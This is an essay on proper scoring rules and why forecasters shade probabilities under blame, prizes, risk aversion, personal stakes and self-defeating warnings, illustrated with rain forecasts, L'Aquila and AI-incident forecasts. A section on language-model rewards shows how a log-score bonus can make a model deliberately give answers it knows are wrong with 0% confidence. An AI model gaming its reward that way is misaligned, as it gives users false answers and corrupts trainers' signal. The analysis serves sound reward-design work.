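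The choice of proper score matters more in some cases than in others. *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions* (2025) cites a test by Merkle and Steyvers in which some proper scores ranked forecasters almost identically and others ranked them quite differently. Tammet and colleagues show that an error can affect decisions at one threshold but not at another. In one of their simulations, two models gave independent evidence about whether an answer was faulty. The right way to combine their probabilities was to multiply the odds, but averaging the probabilities led to the same decisions at a threshold of 50%. At 20%, averaging raised the avoidable loss from 0.165 to 0.182. The threshold for acting against a disaster is usually far below 50%, so an evaluator who checks only thresholds near 50% could easily miss the errors that matter.

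### Paying for effort

The weights also affect how much reason a forecaster has to do more research. Suppose the analyst could commission an investigation that is equally likely to lower the credence from 5% to 1% or raise it to 9%. Under the Brier score, the investigation would reduce the expected penalty by 0.0016, as much as one that was equally likely to move a credence from 50% to 46% or 54%. Under the logarithmic score, it would reduce the expected penalty by 0.019, about six times the reduction that score gives for the investigation at 50%. An institute that wants its analysts to study rare disasters closely may therefore prefer the logarithmic score, or one with even more weight on low thresholds.

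Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, turned this into a design problem. Their forecaster has to predict tomorrow's toss of a biased coin and can pay to make practice tosses today. All proper scores reward the forecaster for reporting the resulting belief, but some make it worth paying for more tosses. After putting the scores on a common scale, the researchers derived an index of the forecaster's eventual error. In terms of threshold weights, it is

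∫ (x(1 − x)/v(x))^(1/4) dx, from 0 to 1

where x is the coin's true probability of heads and a lower index is better. When tosses are cheap, the average error is proportional to this index times the fourth root of the price of a toss. The index assumes that every bias is equally likely, so the score that minimizes it is not necessarily the best one for rare disasters. But it shows that a sponsor can buy more careful forecasts by moving the weights, without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

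An evaluator who wants to emphasize extreme events should give more weight to extreme thresholds rather than score only the occasions when an extreme event occurred. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, shows that forecasters can game the second method but not the first. In a simulated comparison, two forecasting systems had almost the same average squared error, but one was significantly better when the score emphasized high values. The evaluator also needs to set the weights before the outcome is known. If an institute decided only after an incident that low thresholds were the important ones, it would be changing the penalty in response to the outcome, and analysts who expected this would have a reason to shade their forecasts.

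## Penalties that depend on what happened, and the bias they cause

An employer who forgives false alarms but punishes missed disasters is applying an outcome weight, even if nobody has written one down. Suppose the analyst's institute multiplies the Brier penalty by ten in a year with an incident and leaves it unchanged in a quiet year. If the analyst's credence in an incident is 5%, the honest report has an expected penalty of 0.454, while a report of 20% has one of 0.358. Any report between 5% and 64% does better than the honest one. An analyst who shades the forecast upward is responding correctly to the score as the institute has changed it.

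### How far the best report moves

Let w1 multiply the penalty if the event happens and w0 multiply it if it does not. Under the Brier score the expected penalty is

w1 p(1 − r)² + w0 (1 − p)r²

and its slope is zero when w1 p(1 − r) = w0 (1 − p)r. Rearranged, this gives

r/(1 − r) = (w1/w0) × p/(1 − p)

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds of the event, so the odds of the best report equal the odds of the credence multiplied by the ratio of the weights. The analyst's credence has odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or 34.5%.

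Under the logarithmic score the slope is −w1 p/r + w0 (1 − p)/(1 − r), and setting it to zero gives the same equation. The two scores agree for a general reason. Write W for w1 p + w0 (1 − p), and q for w1 p/W. The weighted expected penalty is then W times

q × (penalty if the event happens) + (1 − q) × (penalty if it does not)

This is the ordinary expected penalty of a forecaster whose credence is q. If the original score is strictly proper, the best report is therefore q, whose odds are given by the formula. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) gives the same result for forecasts of any quantity, such as a day's rainfall. When a proper score is weighted by the outcome, the best report is a weighted version of the forecaster's beliefs.

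Only the ratio of the weights matters, and its effect is largest, in proportion, on rare events:

| Credence | Best report, ratio 2 | Best report, ratio 10 | Best report, ratio 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 34.5% | 84.0% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 71.4% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% |

For an analyst who believes 5%, the 20% that was first tempting would be the best report if a miss weighed 4.75 times as much as a false alarm. If the employer mainly minds false alarms, the best report is lower than 5%. It is about 0.5% if a false alarm weighs ten times as much as a miss.

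An institute that sets its weights to reflect what its readers stand to lose counts those losses twice, once in the analyst's score and again in the readers' own action thresholds. For the hospital group with the 10% action threshold, doing nothing before an incident is nine times as costly as taking a needless precaution. If the institute therefore sets w1/w0 to nine, the analyst reports 32%, and the group spends $1 million to save an expected $0.5 million. The group would now act whenever the analyst's credence was above 1.2%.

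### Who can undo the shading

A reader who knows the weights can recover the analyst's credence by dividing the odds of the report by w1/w0. For example, a report of 34.5% has odds of 10 to 19. If w1/w0 is ten, dividing by it gives odds of 1 to 19, or a credence of 5%. The analyst has no reason to shade the report further in response to this correction, because the institute scores the stated number, not the corrected one.

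A reported 34.5% is almost impossible to interpret without knowing the weights. It could come from an honest forecaster who believes 34.5%, from one who believes 21% and faces a ratio of two, or from one who believes 1% and faces a ratio of about 52. Nobody publishes how heavily forecasters are blamed for each kind of error, and forecasters at different institutions probably face different weights, so their numbers are not comparable either. An average of several such reports mixes what the forecasters believe with the blame they expect.

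If a long record shows that incidents follow only 5% of the forecasts of 34.5%, a reader can work out the penalty ratio from the gap between the two percentages. Building that record takes a season or two for rain, but much longer for annual forecasts of severe AI incidents. A forecaster whose 34.5% was honest and correct would still see five years in a row without an incident about 12% of the time.

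An evaluator can keep outcome weights and still get honest reports by doing the shading for the forecaster. Allen and colleagues describe such a method, which they credit to Holzmann and Klar. The evaluator first applies the weights to the forecast, then computes the weighted penalty. If the analyst honestly reports 5%, the institute converts it to 34.5%, and the penalty is ten times 0.429 after an incident or 0.119 after a quiet year. The expected penalty is 0.328, the lowest the analyst could have reached by shading, so the analyst has no reason to shade the report.

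### Judging forecasters only after disasters

In practice, w0 is often zero when the public judges forecasts, because journalists look up old forecasts after a crash or a flood but seldom after an ordinary month. The best report is then 100% for any credence above zero. Even a reader who knows the weights cannot recover the forecaster's credence, because a forecaster who believes 0.1% and one who believes 40% both report 100%. The repair also fails, because it converts every report to 100% and gives everyone a penalty of zero.

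Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, studied this practice for quantities such as economic growth, where an extreme event is an unusually high or low value. Their explanation follows the same steps as the argument with q. Suppose the forecaster believes that the outcome y has density g(y), and the evaluator multiplies a proper score by a weight w(y). The expected score is then proportional to an ordinary expected score under the density

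w(y)g(y) / ∫ w(z)g(z) dz

and since the original score is proper, this density is the best report. If the weight is 1 above some high threshold and 0 below it, the forecaster should announce that the outcome is certain to exceed the threshold. Scoring only the extreme cases produces the same ranking of forecasters as using that weight.

They also ran a simulation to show how badly the ranking can go wrong. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and unpredictable noise, with variance 2/3. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. A second knew only the long-run average and always reported zero. A third, the "extremist", knew as much as the first but added 2.5 to every forecast. The average absolute errors over 10,000 outcomes were:

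| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Long-run average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist's average error is about four times the ideal forecaster's, but the extremist does better on the largest outcomes, because extreme outcomes are usually due in part to noise that nobody could foresee. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. Someone who looked only at those cases would conclude that the ideal forecaster was complacent.

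Asking for full probability distributions does not remove the problem. Under a score that adds up Brier scores across all thresholds, where lower is better, the ideal forecaster scored 0.46 overall and the extremist scored 2.05. On the largest outcomes, however, the ideal forecaster did worse, scoring 0.96 to the extremist's 0.79. The ideal forecaster again did better under proper scores that weighted high thresholds instead of high outcomes.

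The reversal depends on outcomes being hard to predict. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small, the ideal forecaster also scored best on the extreme outcomes, because good forecasts were then close to those outcomes. They name economic and seismological forecasting as fields where the noise is large, and forecasting AI accidents may well be another.

They found the same thing in real data when they compared four statistical models of American economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model whose coefficients and volatility could change over time did best when they scored every quarter. When they scored only the roughly 10% of quarters with the weakest growth or the highest inflation, a simpler model with constant volatility beat it on both variables. The restricted scores for inflation also made all four models look better at forecasting a year ahead than at forecasting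 the current quarter, which is hard to believe.

Evaluators sometimes try to avoid this bias by choosing cases in another way. Taggart considers a weather agency that wants to know whether system B predicts heavy rain better than system A, where B sees A's forecast before issuing its own. If the agency scores only hours with at least 20 mm of rain, B should forecast the average it expects on the assumption that at least 20 mm will fall. If the agency scores hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B can sometimes gain by forecasting exactly 20 to bring an hour into the comparison. If only A's forecasts decide which hours count, B cannot cheat, but A can avoid the comparison by never forecasting at least 20 mm. Sorting past forecasts by what they predicted is a sound way to check them, as Lerch and colleagues point out, but it is less safe once forecasters know that their funding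 depends on it.

### L'Aquila

The best-known case of blame after a disaster is the prosecution that followed the 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, in central Italy, which killed 309 people. Lerch and colleagues recount the case. Prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial in 2011 for not warning the public, over the protests of many scientists. In October 2012 the court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The case ended at the Supreme Court in Rome in November 2015, with all six scientists acquitted. The court upheld the conviction of the official, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection department, whose sentence had been reduced to two years in 2014.

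The charge concerned a warning, not a numerical forecast, so the case is evidence of an incentive to shade forecasts but not that anyone did so. The incentive is strong, though. Suppose a seismologist gives a destructive earthquake a 0.1% chance in the coming week. If a miss weighs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best report is 9%, and if it weighs 1,000 times as much, the best report is 50%. The acquittals reduce the weight, but not to one, because a scientist who expects to win on appeal still expects to spend several years as a defendant. False alarms also do harm, through needless evacuations and lost trust, and nobody has measured the relative weight of a miss and a false alarm.

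Praise can have the same effect as blame. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, newspapers celebrated the economists who had predicted it, and Lerch and colleagues list headlines such as "Dr. Doom" and "He told us so". They also cite Denrell and Fang's study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters, which found that those who did better on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. Employers who hire forecasters because of one dramatic success will tend to hire people who predict extreme outcomes.

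### Rain forecasts

Shading is easier to measure in weather forecasts because there are many of them. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared the American broadcaster's forecasts with recorded rain at 42 locations between November 2004 and January 2006. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, rain fell 5.5% of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average probability was 23.2%, while rain fell 18.0% of the time. The average probability exceeded the frequency of rain by 8.6 percentage points in the warm half of the year and by 2.9 in the cool half.

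The popular explanation is that forecasters bias their forecasts to avoid blame. In an article quoted at length in Curry (2012), *the weatherman is not a moron*, the statistician Nate Silver wrote that people do not mind an unexpectedly dry day but curse the forecaster when rain ruins a picnic. Bruce Rose, a former vice president of the Weather Channel, told Silver that if its forecasts had no bias, "we'd probably be in trouble". In a passage from his book reproduced by the economics website Econlib, Silver goes further and says that the channel biases its forecasts deliberately, for economic reasons, and admits it.

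The measurements only partly fit this explanation. If a constant outcome weight had turned a credence of 5.5% into a report of 20%, a miss would have weighed about 4.3 times as much as a false alarm. The same weight would turn a credence of 13% into a report of 40%, yet Bickel and Kim found that near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were about right. Perhaps viewers complain only when a forecast was low enough to make them leave the umbrella at home. This guess goes beyond the formula, because it makes the weight depend on the report as well as on the weather.

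Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, do not mention blame. They suggest that the bias could be a by-product of the forecasters' editing software. Forecasters changed a description, say from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", instead of setting the probability directly, and a program then made the smallest adjustment to the underlying numbers that would fit the new words. Since any probability up to 29% counted as dry, the program seems to have treated all such probabilities as nearly equivalent. The forecasts for eight days ahead are also evidence against a purely human motive, because people rarely edited them, yet they were too wet by the same 5.2 points as the same-day forecasts.

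A later and much larger check found that the overall excess had gone. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, examined almost 13 million forecasts for 734 stations from November 2008 to October 2010. The Weather Channel's figures from the two studies were:

| Period and forecasts | Average forecast | Frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–06, same day | 23.2% | 18.0% |
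| 2004–06, one day ahead | 24.5% | 21.2% |
| 2008–10, one day ahead, cool season | 24.8% | 21.6% |
| 2008–10, one day ahead, warm season | 22.5% | 21.8% |
| 2008–10, one to nine days ahead, cool season | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| 2008–10, one to nine days ahead, warm season | 20.8% | 21.9% |

Some excess remained in forecasts made one, eight and nine days ahead, and the later study left out same-day forecasts, where the earlier bias had been largest. Another commercial provider, CustomWeather, gave probabilities that were too low on average at every range. The measurements therefore support a wet bias at one company in one period, not a general habit of commercial forecasters. Which?'s *What a rain cloud really means on weather apps* reports a University of Reading test that rated the Weather Channel the most accurate and found that BBC Weather overestimated the amount of rain, which is different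 from overestimating its probability.

The excess in 2004–06 is therefore well established. The motive is plausible but much less well established, because the evidence is mainly what Rose and the company told a journalist, and nobody has separated the part due to blame from the part due to software. There is firmer evidence that the company adjusted another number for its audience. Bickel and colleagues report that the Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasts of 50% because it believed viewers would take them to mean that the forecaster did not know. In a country where it rains on about one day in five, a 50% forecast means that rain is much more likely than usual, and avoiding it made the forecasts worse.

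### Contests that only the winner profits from

A prize for first place also makes the value of a score depend on what happens, because a good score wins nothing if someone else has a better one. The prize pushes reports in a different direction from blame. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own proper score, and found that they should typically exaggerate towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer.

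For a rare disaster, this usually means reporting too low a probability. Suppose the analyst and one rival both believe 5%, the rival reports 5%, and the better Brier score on this single question wins a prize. The analyst has a 95% chance of winning by reporting 4%, which scores better if there is no incident, but only a 5% chance by reporting 6%. The rival can reason the same way, and both end up reporting probabilities near zero.

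With many contestants, a contrarian report becomes attractive. If everyone else reports 0% and a random draw breaks ties, joining them gives each of n contestants a 1/n chance of the prize, whether or not there is an incident. Reporting anything above 0% wins outright if the incident happens, which has a 5% chance, so it is the better option when there are more than 20 contestants. A contestant may therefore predict a disaster they believe is very unlikely, simply because nobody else has done so. Late in a tournament, the incentive can reverse again for the leader, as it did for MacKay, who moved towards caution to protect a lead.

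Readers who take such reports at face value will think the contestants are overconfident, even if their private credences are excellent. Lichtendahl and Winkler show that a decision maker who knows how the contestants exaggerate can adjust for it and remain well calibrated, much as a reader who knows the outcome weights can correct for them. They also propose a strictly proper joint scoring rule that removes the forecasters' incentive to compete.

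Another solution is to award the prize by lottery. Give each of n contestants a chance of winning equal to

(1/n) × (1 − own Brier penalty + average Brier penalty of the others)

These chances add up to 1 and never fall below zero. Each contestant's chance falls in a straight line as their own penalty rises, so they do best by reporting honestly. But luck decides most of the contest. If the analyst reports 5%, a single rival reports 20% and the year is quiet, the analyst's chance of the prize is only 52%. Organisers who want the most accurate forecaster to win need many questions. Large tournaments that simply pay the highest total are still more common than this method.

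### Weights in machine learning

Engineers who train a model to detect rare events often apply outcome weights on purpose. If only 5% of an AI system's answers are faulty, a detector can be right 95% of the time by never raising an alarm. Engineers commonly respond by multiplying the training penalty for faulty cases by 19, so that the two classes count equally. Including each faulty example 19 times has the same effect, and discarding 18 of every 19 sound examples has roughly the same effect.

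If the training penalty is a proper score such as the logarithmic score, the formula for the blamed analyst also applies to the detector. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the detector's output has 19 times the correct odds. An answer with a 5% chance of being faulty gets 50%, and one with a 1% chance gets 16%.

The total error can be large. If 9,000 answers each have a 2% chance of a fault and another 1,000 each have a 32% chance, about 500 of the 10,000 should be faulty. The weighted detector assigns a probability of 28% to each answer in the first group and 90% to each in the second. Those probabilities add up to about 3,400 faults, nearly seven times the expected number.

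Common tests can miss this bias. The weights raise every probability but leave their order unchanged, so a measure of how well the detector ranks answers will not reveal the problem. The alarms will not look wrong either, because raising an alarm when the weighted output exceeds 50% is the same as raising one when the true probability exceeds 5%, which may be a sensible threshold. Weighting is harmless if the engineer wants only an alarm, but it causes errors if someone reads the output as a probability or compares it with a threshold that already accounts for the harm of a miss. An engineer who knows the weights can correct the output by dividing the odds by 19, or can train without weights and lower the threshold instead.

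Rewards for language models raise a related problem. A model that earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one has no incentive to state its confidence accurately. A trainer can add one by subtracting a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability p of being correct and the model states r, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (r − p)² = p² − (r − p)²

The best r is p, which gives a reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

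The logarithmic score is also proper, but adding it to the same reward can lead a model to give wrong answers deliberately. With honest confidence, an answer that has a 50% chance of being correct earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, earns exactly zero. Unless the model can find an answer with at least a 65% chance of being correct, it earns more on average by giving one it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The proof that honest reporting is optimal doesn't rule this out because it holds p fixed, and a model that chooses its answer also chooses p.

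Weighting penalties by outcome distorts these rewards just as it distorts an analyst's. A trainer worried about confident mistakes might multiply the Brier penalty by ten whenever the answer is wrong. For an answer with a 90% chance of being correct, this changes the effective odds from 9:1 to 9:10, so stating 47% confidence minimizes the expected penalty.

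## Forecasters with an interest in the event or in the response

An outcome weight can come from the forecaster's own circumstances, even if the evaluator treats every outcome alike. The proof holds however much the analyst would lose in an incident, but it assumes that a point of score is worth the same whether or not the incident happens. Serious events often violate that assumption because they can make people poorer or make money less useful.

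### Rewards that are worth more in one outcome

In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler studied three ways of getting a probability from an expert: scoring rules, lotteries, and promissory notes, which pay a fixed sum if the event happens. If an extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert, all three lead to an honest report, however much the expert stands to lose from the event. If the value of a dollar depends on the expert's wealth, a stake in the event can distort the report under all three.

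Suppose the value of an extra dollar to the analyst is inversely proportional to the analyst's wealth, and an incident would halve that wealth. A small reward is then worth twice as much after an incident as in a year without one. By the odds formula, an analyst who believes the probability of an incident is 5% does best to report 9.5%.

Misfortune can also make money worth less. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed by a neurological illness. She thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year, and she would value extra money more if he recovered and they could spend it together. If she would value it twice as much, her best report under a quadratic rule such as the Brier score is 18%, which is odds of 2 to 9 instead of the 1 to 9 she believes.

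Tsakas's own figures are more extreme. The woman will pay at most $10,000 for a policy that pays $100,000 if her husband remains paralysed. An observer who assumed that she valued money equally either way would conclude that she gave him a 90% chance of recovery, and she would also report 90% under the quadratic rule. In fact she believes his chance is 10%, and money is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. An employer who relied on her report, and who would extend the husband's contract only if his chance of recovery was above 80%, would wrongly extend it. Offering her more bets on his recovery would not reveal her belief, because someone who believed 90% and valued money equally in both cases would choose the same bets.

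In a catastrophe, rewards might lose nine tenths of their value, perhaps because banks have closed and there is little to buy. The effective odds then fall from 1 to 19 to 1 to 190, so an analyst who believes the probability is 5% does best by reporting about 0.5%. The stakes therefore lower the reported probability, whereas a safety margin would raise it. A hospital group that acts at a threshold of 1% would skip a precaution that is justified at 5%.

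The date of payment can shift the report in the opposite direction. Many forecasts are about whether something will happen before a distant deadline. If it happens, the evaluator can pay at once, but if it doesn't, the forecaster has to wait until the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives an incident a 20% chance over the next ten years, spread evenly across the decade, and values a reward about 10% less for each year of waiting. A reward paid after an incident is then worth about 1.7 times as much, on average, as one paid after a decade without an incident, so the forecaster does best by reporting about 30%.

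Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that forecasters have an incentive to misreport under any strictly proper score if they discount the future and the evaluator pays when the event occurs. They found strong evidence of this in tournament data from the forecasting platform Metaculus, and infer that existing forecasts of such events probably overstate the chance of an early occurrence. But if something can rule the event out early, as when a candidate for chief executive dies before the post falls vacant, forecasters may gain by reporting too low a probability. Paying everyone at the deadline would remove the distortion, though forecasters would have little incentive to work carefully for a reward ten years away.

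### Fear of a bad score

In an example from Liu and Saona, an analyst believes a project has a 75% chance of success and receives 100 minus 100 times the Brier penalty. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% pays 75 either way. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will report 50%, giving up 6.25 on average for a certain payment.

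When the event is a rare disaster, the same dislike of risk raises the report. An analyst who honestly reports 5% receives 99.75 in a quiet year but only 9.75 after an incident, and a higher report increases the smaller payment. The analyst raises the report to guard against a low payment and would do the same with a 5% chance of rain, though readers may mistake the higher number for caution about the disaster.

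Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove that under the usual scores, which treat the two outcomes symmetrically, a risk-averse forecaster reports a number between their credence and 50%. The cause is again that a reward is worth more in one outcome. Here the forecaster's own report creates the difference, by paying little in the outcome the forecaster thought unlikely. For the logarithmic score and one standard model of risk aversion, they derive a formula:

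r/(1 − r) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(1 + k))

where k is the forecaster's aversion to risk multiplied by the size of the payments. Some values:

| Credence | Report, k = 0.1 | Report, k = 0.5 | Report, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 93.6% | 87.7% | 81.3% |

An analyst who believes 5% may therefore report nearly 20% without any concern for the victims. The bottom row shows how to tell the two motives apart, because a forecaster who shades a forecast for safety would not lower a 95% chance of disaster. But few forecasters of catastrophes ever believe disaster is that likely, so this test is rarely possible.

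Risk-averse reports also don't add up as probabilities should. Suppose an analyst distinguishes ten mutually exclusive causes of an incident and gives each a 1% chance. With k at 1, the analyst reports 9.1% for each cause when asked about them separately, or 91% in total. When asked a single question about an incident from any of the ten, the analyst reports 25%, although their credence is 10%.

Larger rewards can make the problem worse. An institute that multiplies all its scores by 1,000 does no harm if its analysts are neutral to risk, but in this model it multiplies k by 1,000 and pushes nearly every report close to 50%. In another common model, where people care about proportional changes in their payment, the size of the rewards makes no difference. Very small payments largely avoid the problem if the expert has no stake in the event, as Kadane and Winkler showed, but they give the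 expert little reason to work.

### Recovering the credence

One remedy for risk aversion is to pay in lottery tickets. The institute fixes a prize and gives the analyst a chance of winning it equal to 1 minus the Brier penalty. Reporting 5% gives a 9.75% chance of the prize after an incident and a 99.75% chance in a quiet year, which is 95.25% overall given the analyst's 5% credence in an incident. Reporting 20% gives 93% overall. Because the analyst can only win the prize or not, even a very cautious person should prefer the better chance. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller describe the experimental evidence for the method as mixed. The method also cannot use the logarithmic score unless the evaluator bans reports near 0% and 100%, because an unlimited penalty cannot be converted into a probability.

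Lottery tickets do not help if the prize is worth less to the forecaster after a catastrophe. Tsakas (2021) points out in *Identification of misreported beliefs* that they remove the need to assume the forecaster is indifferent to risk, but we must still assume she has no stake in the event. He also proposes a question for finding out which way a report is biased. Suppose a woman has reported the chance that her husband will recover, and she can choose between two coin tosses. In the first, either she wins a prize and he gets a helpful drug, or neither happens. In the second, she wins the prize or he gets the drug, but not both. If she prefers the first toss, money is worth more to her when he recovers, and the chance she reported was too high.

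Another remedy for risk aversion is to adjust the payments. An evaluator who knows how much the forecaster values each sum of money can choose payments so that their value to the forecaster, rather than their amount, follows a proper score. For example, if a forecaster values a payment by its logarithm, the evaluator should pay in proportion to the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The value of the payment to that forecaster then follows the logarithmic score, although the same scheme would drive a risk-neutral forecaster to report 0% or 100%.

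The evaluator seldom knows a forecaster's attitude to risk that precisely, and no score can make up for not knowing it. Liu and Saona characterise the payments that keep forecasters honest at every degree of risk aversion in their model. Except when a forecaster reports complete certainty, these payments can depend only on which outcome the forecaster called more likely. Like grading by accuracy, they are of little use for rare disasters.

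When the forecaster has a stake in the event, Tsakas proposes asking about a proxy, a second uncertain fact that the forecaster doesn't care about once the outcome is known. Suppose the husband joins a drug trial with a 50% chance of receiving a placebo. The questioner asks his wife how likely it is that he had the placebo if he recovers and if he doesn't, then scores only the answer for the case that occurs. Money may be worth far more to her if he recovers, but that raises the value of every possible answer to the first question by the same factor, so she has no reason to misreport her probability.

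If she believes that he has a 10% chance of recovery with the placebo and 30% with the drug, her honest answers are a 25% chance that he got the placebo if he recovers and a 56.25% chance if he doesn't. These answers fit a 50% chance of the placebo only if his overall chance of recovery is 20%. The chance that he gets the placebo and recovers is then 5% (25% of 20%), and dividing by the 50% chance of the placebo gives her original 10%. The questioner can also deal with risk aversion by paying for both answers in lottery tickets.

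Proxies other than a drug can also work. The questioner could tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan whose diagnoses mean nothing. An institute could do the same with a prediction of an AI incident, but for rare events the method is very sensitive to rounding. Suppose an analyst believes an incident is 5% likely, and would believe 10% if a real expert predicted one. The analyst should then say that the source is a charlatan with probability 33.3% if there is an incident and 51.35% if there is not. If the 51.35% is rounded to 51%, the inferred credence is 3.8%, and if it is rounded to 52%, the inferred credence is 7.1%.

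### Exaggerating for the public good

All these remedies assume that the forecaster doesn't care what readers do with the number, which isn't true of an analyst who wants to protect the public. Suppose an incident would cost each unprotected user 100, and the analyst gives it a 3% chance but considers publishing 15%. The case for publishing 15% has four premises: users would do too little at 3%, they would believe the 15%, their changes of plan would do more good than harm overall, and no honest statement would work as well.

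Users who weigh their own losses correctly will not do too little in response to an honest forecast. A user who can prevent a loss of 100 by spending 10 should act only if the probability of the event is above 10%, and so does nothing at 3%. If the analyst believes 3% but reports 15%, the user spends 10 on a precaution that seems to save 15 on average. By the analyst's own credence it saves only 3, so the user's expected net loss is 7. The possible loss of 100 has again been counted twice, in the user's threshold and in the analyst's report.

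Other users do respond badly to accurate forecasts. Someone who ignores every risk below 10% will not pay 1 to prevent a 3% chance of losing 100, although paying would leave them better off by 2 on average. A company may also ignore harm to strangers. If it would bear only 10 of the 100, it will not pay 2 for a precaution unless the probability is above 20%, whereas it would pay at anything above 2% if it counted the whole loss. To get this company to pay, the analyst would have to publish a probability above 20%. This is probably the best case for exaggeration, because the company's threshold is wrong from society's point of view and better information will not correct it.

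But all the users read the same forecast. If the analyst publishes 15%, each inattentive user gains 2 and each careful user with a precaution costing 10 loses 7, so the total improves only if there are more than 3.5 inattentive users for each of these careful users. An analyst who knows only their own field is unlikely to know that ratio. A forecast high enough to make the negligent company act would also mislead even more of the careful users.

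Users may also stop believing the reports. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, notes that a decision maker who knows an expert's interests can anticipate the misreporting and respond differently, which would generally leave the decision maker unsure what the expert believes. If users learn to divide an alarmed analyst's numbers by five, they read 15% as 3%, and the exaggeration has no effect. If they also divide a colleague's honest 15% by five, the user with a precaution costing 10 doesn't take it and is worse off by 5 on average. How quickly real audiences learn to discount reports is an empirical question, and they may not discount a one-off report at all.

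An honest analyst can instead publish 3% and add that any precaution costing less than 3 is worth taking, or that the company's neighbours would bear nine tenths of the loss. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, observe that defence planners prepare for attacks they consider unlikely, without first agreeing on the probability. A low forecast therefore does not stop readers from preparing if they are used to thinking about consequences.

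Exaggerating a forecast would still do good in some cases, such as when its only reader is negligent, the forecast is made only once and the number has no other use. The mathematics of scoring rules does not rule out such cases, and whether the exaggeration is acceptable depends on the ethics of deceiving people for their own or others' benefit.

### Compensating an interested expert

Boutilier proposes getting honest reports from interested experts by offsetting their interest in the decision. In his example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall, and the local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner. Suppose the mayor hires the hall if the chance of rain is above 30%, and the forecaster believes it is 25%. Reporting slightly more than 30% adds only about 0.0025 to the expected Brier penalty, so even a small favour from the owner would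 matter more to the forecaster than the lost accuracy.

Under a compensation rule, the mayor pays the forecaster according to a proper score and then deducts whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. The gain and the deduction cancel, leaving only the score. Boutilier proves that every proper compensation rule has this form. The mayor must promise a deduction that matches the eventual decision, but does not have to reveal the 30% threshold. No compensation is needed if the forecaster would want the same decision as the mayor at every credence.

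The method works less well when the mayor can only estimate the favour. If the estimate of each benefit has a range of width δ, and the mayor always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle, then the forecaster can gain at most δ by misreporting. Under the Brier score, this keeps the report within √δ of the credence. If δ is 0.0025, the report can be off by up to five percentage points, which matters little for a 25% chance of rain but could turn a 5% chance of disaster into a reported 10%. Multiplying the score by 100 would reduce this limit to half a point, though it might also make a risk-averse forecaster move the report further from the credence.

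Compensation works better when a forecaster is motivated by a private favour than by a public cause. To offset the motive of an analyst who exaggerates to save lives, an institute would have to charge the analyst for every life the precautions saved, at the value the analyst placed on it. The institute would do better to look for a forecaster who agrees with the decision maker about when to act.

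### Warnings that prevent the event

A warning can change the probability it describes. Suppose an AI incident has a 9% chance if the analyst publishes a forecast of 0%, and each percentage point added to the forecast lowers that chance by half a point because companies take more care. A forecast of 6% is then *self-consistent*, meaning that the chance of an incident is 6% once the forecast is published.

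One might expect a proper score to favour the self-consistent report, but it does not. Writing f(r) for the chance of an incident after a report of r, the expected Brier penalty is

f(r)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))r² = 0.09 − 0.68r + 2r²

which is lowest at 17%:

| Report | Chance of an incident after the report | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 0.0900 |
| 6% | 6% | 0.0564 |
| 17% | 0.5% | 0.0322 |

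An analyst who cares only about the score should exaggerate when an alarming forecast helps to prevent incidents. After a report of 6%, the analyst's penalty is 0.8836 if an incident occurs and 0.0036 if none does, so the analyst has a personal reason to prevent one. The exaggeration also makes other people safer, but the published number is wrong. A newcomer who reads 17% and spends 10 to avoid a loss of 100 is worse off by 9.5 on average, because the remaining risk is only 0.5%.

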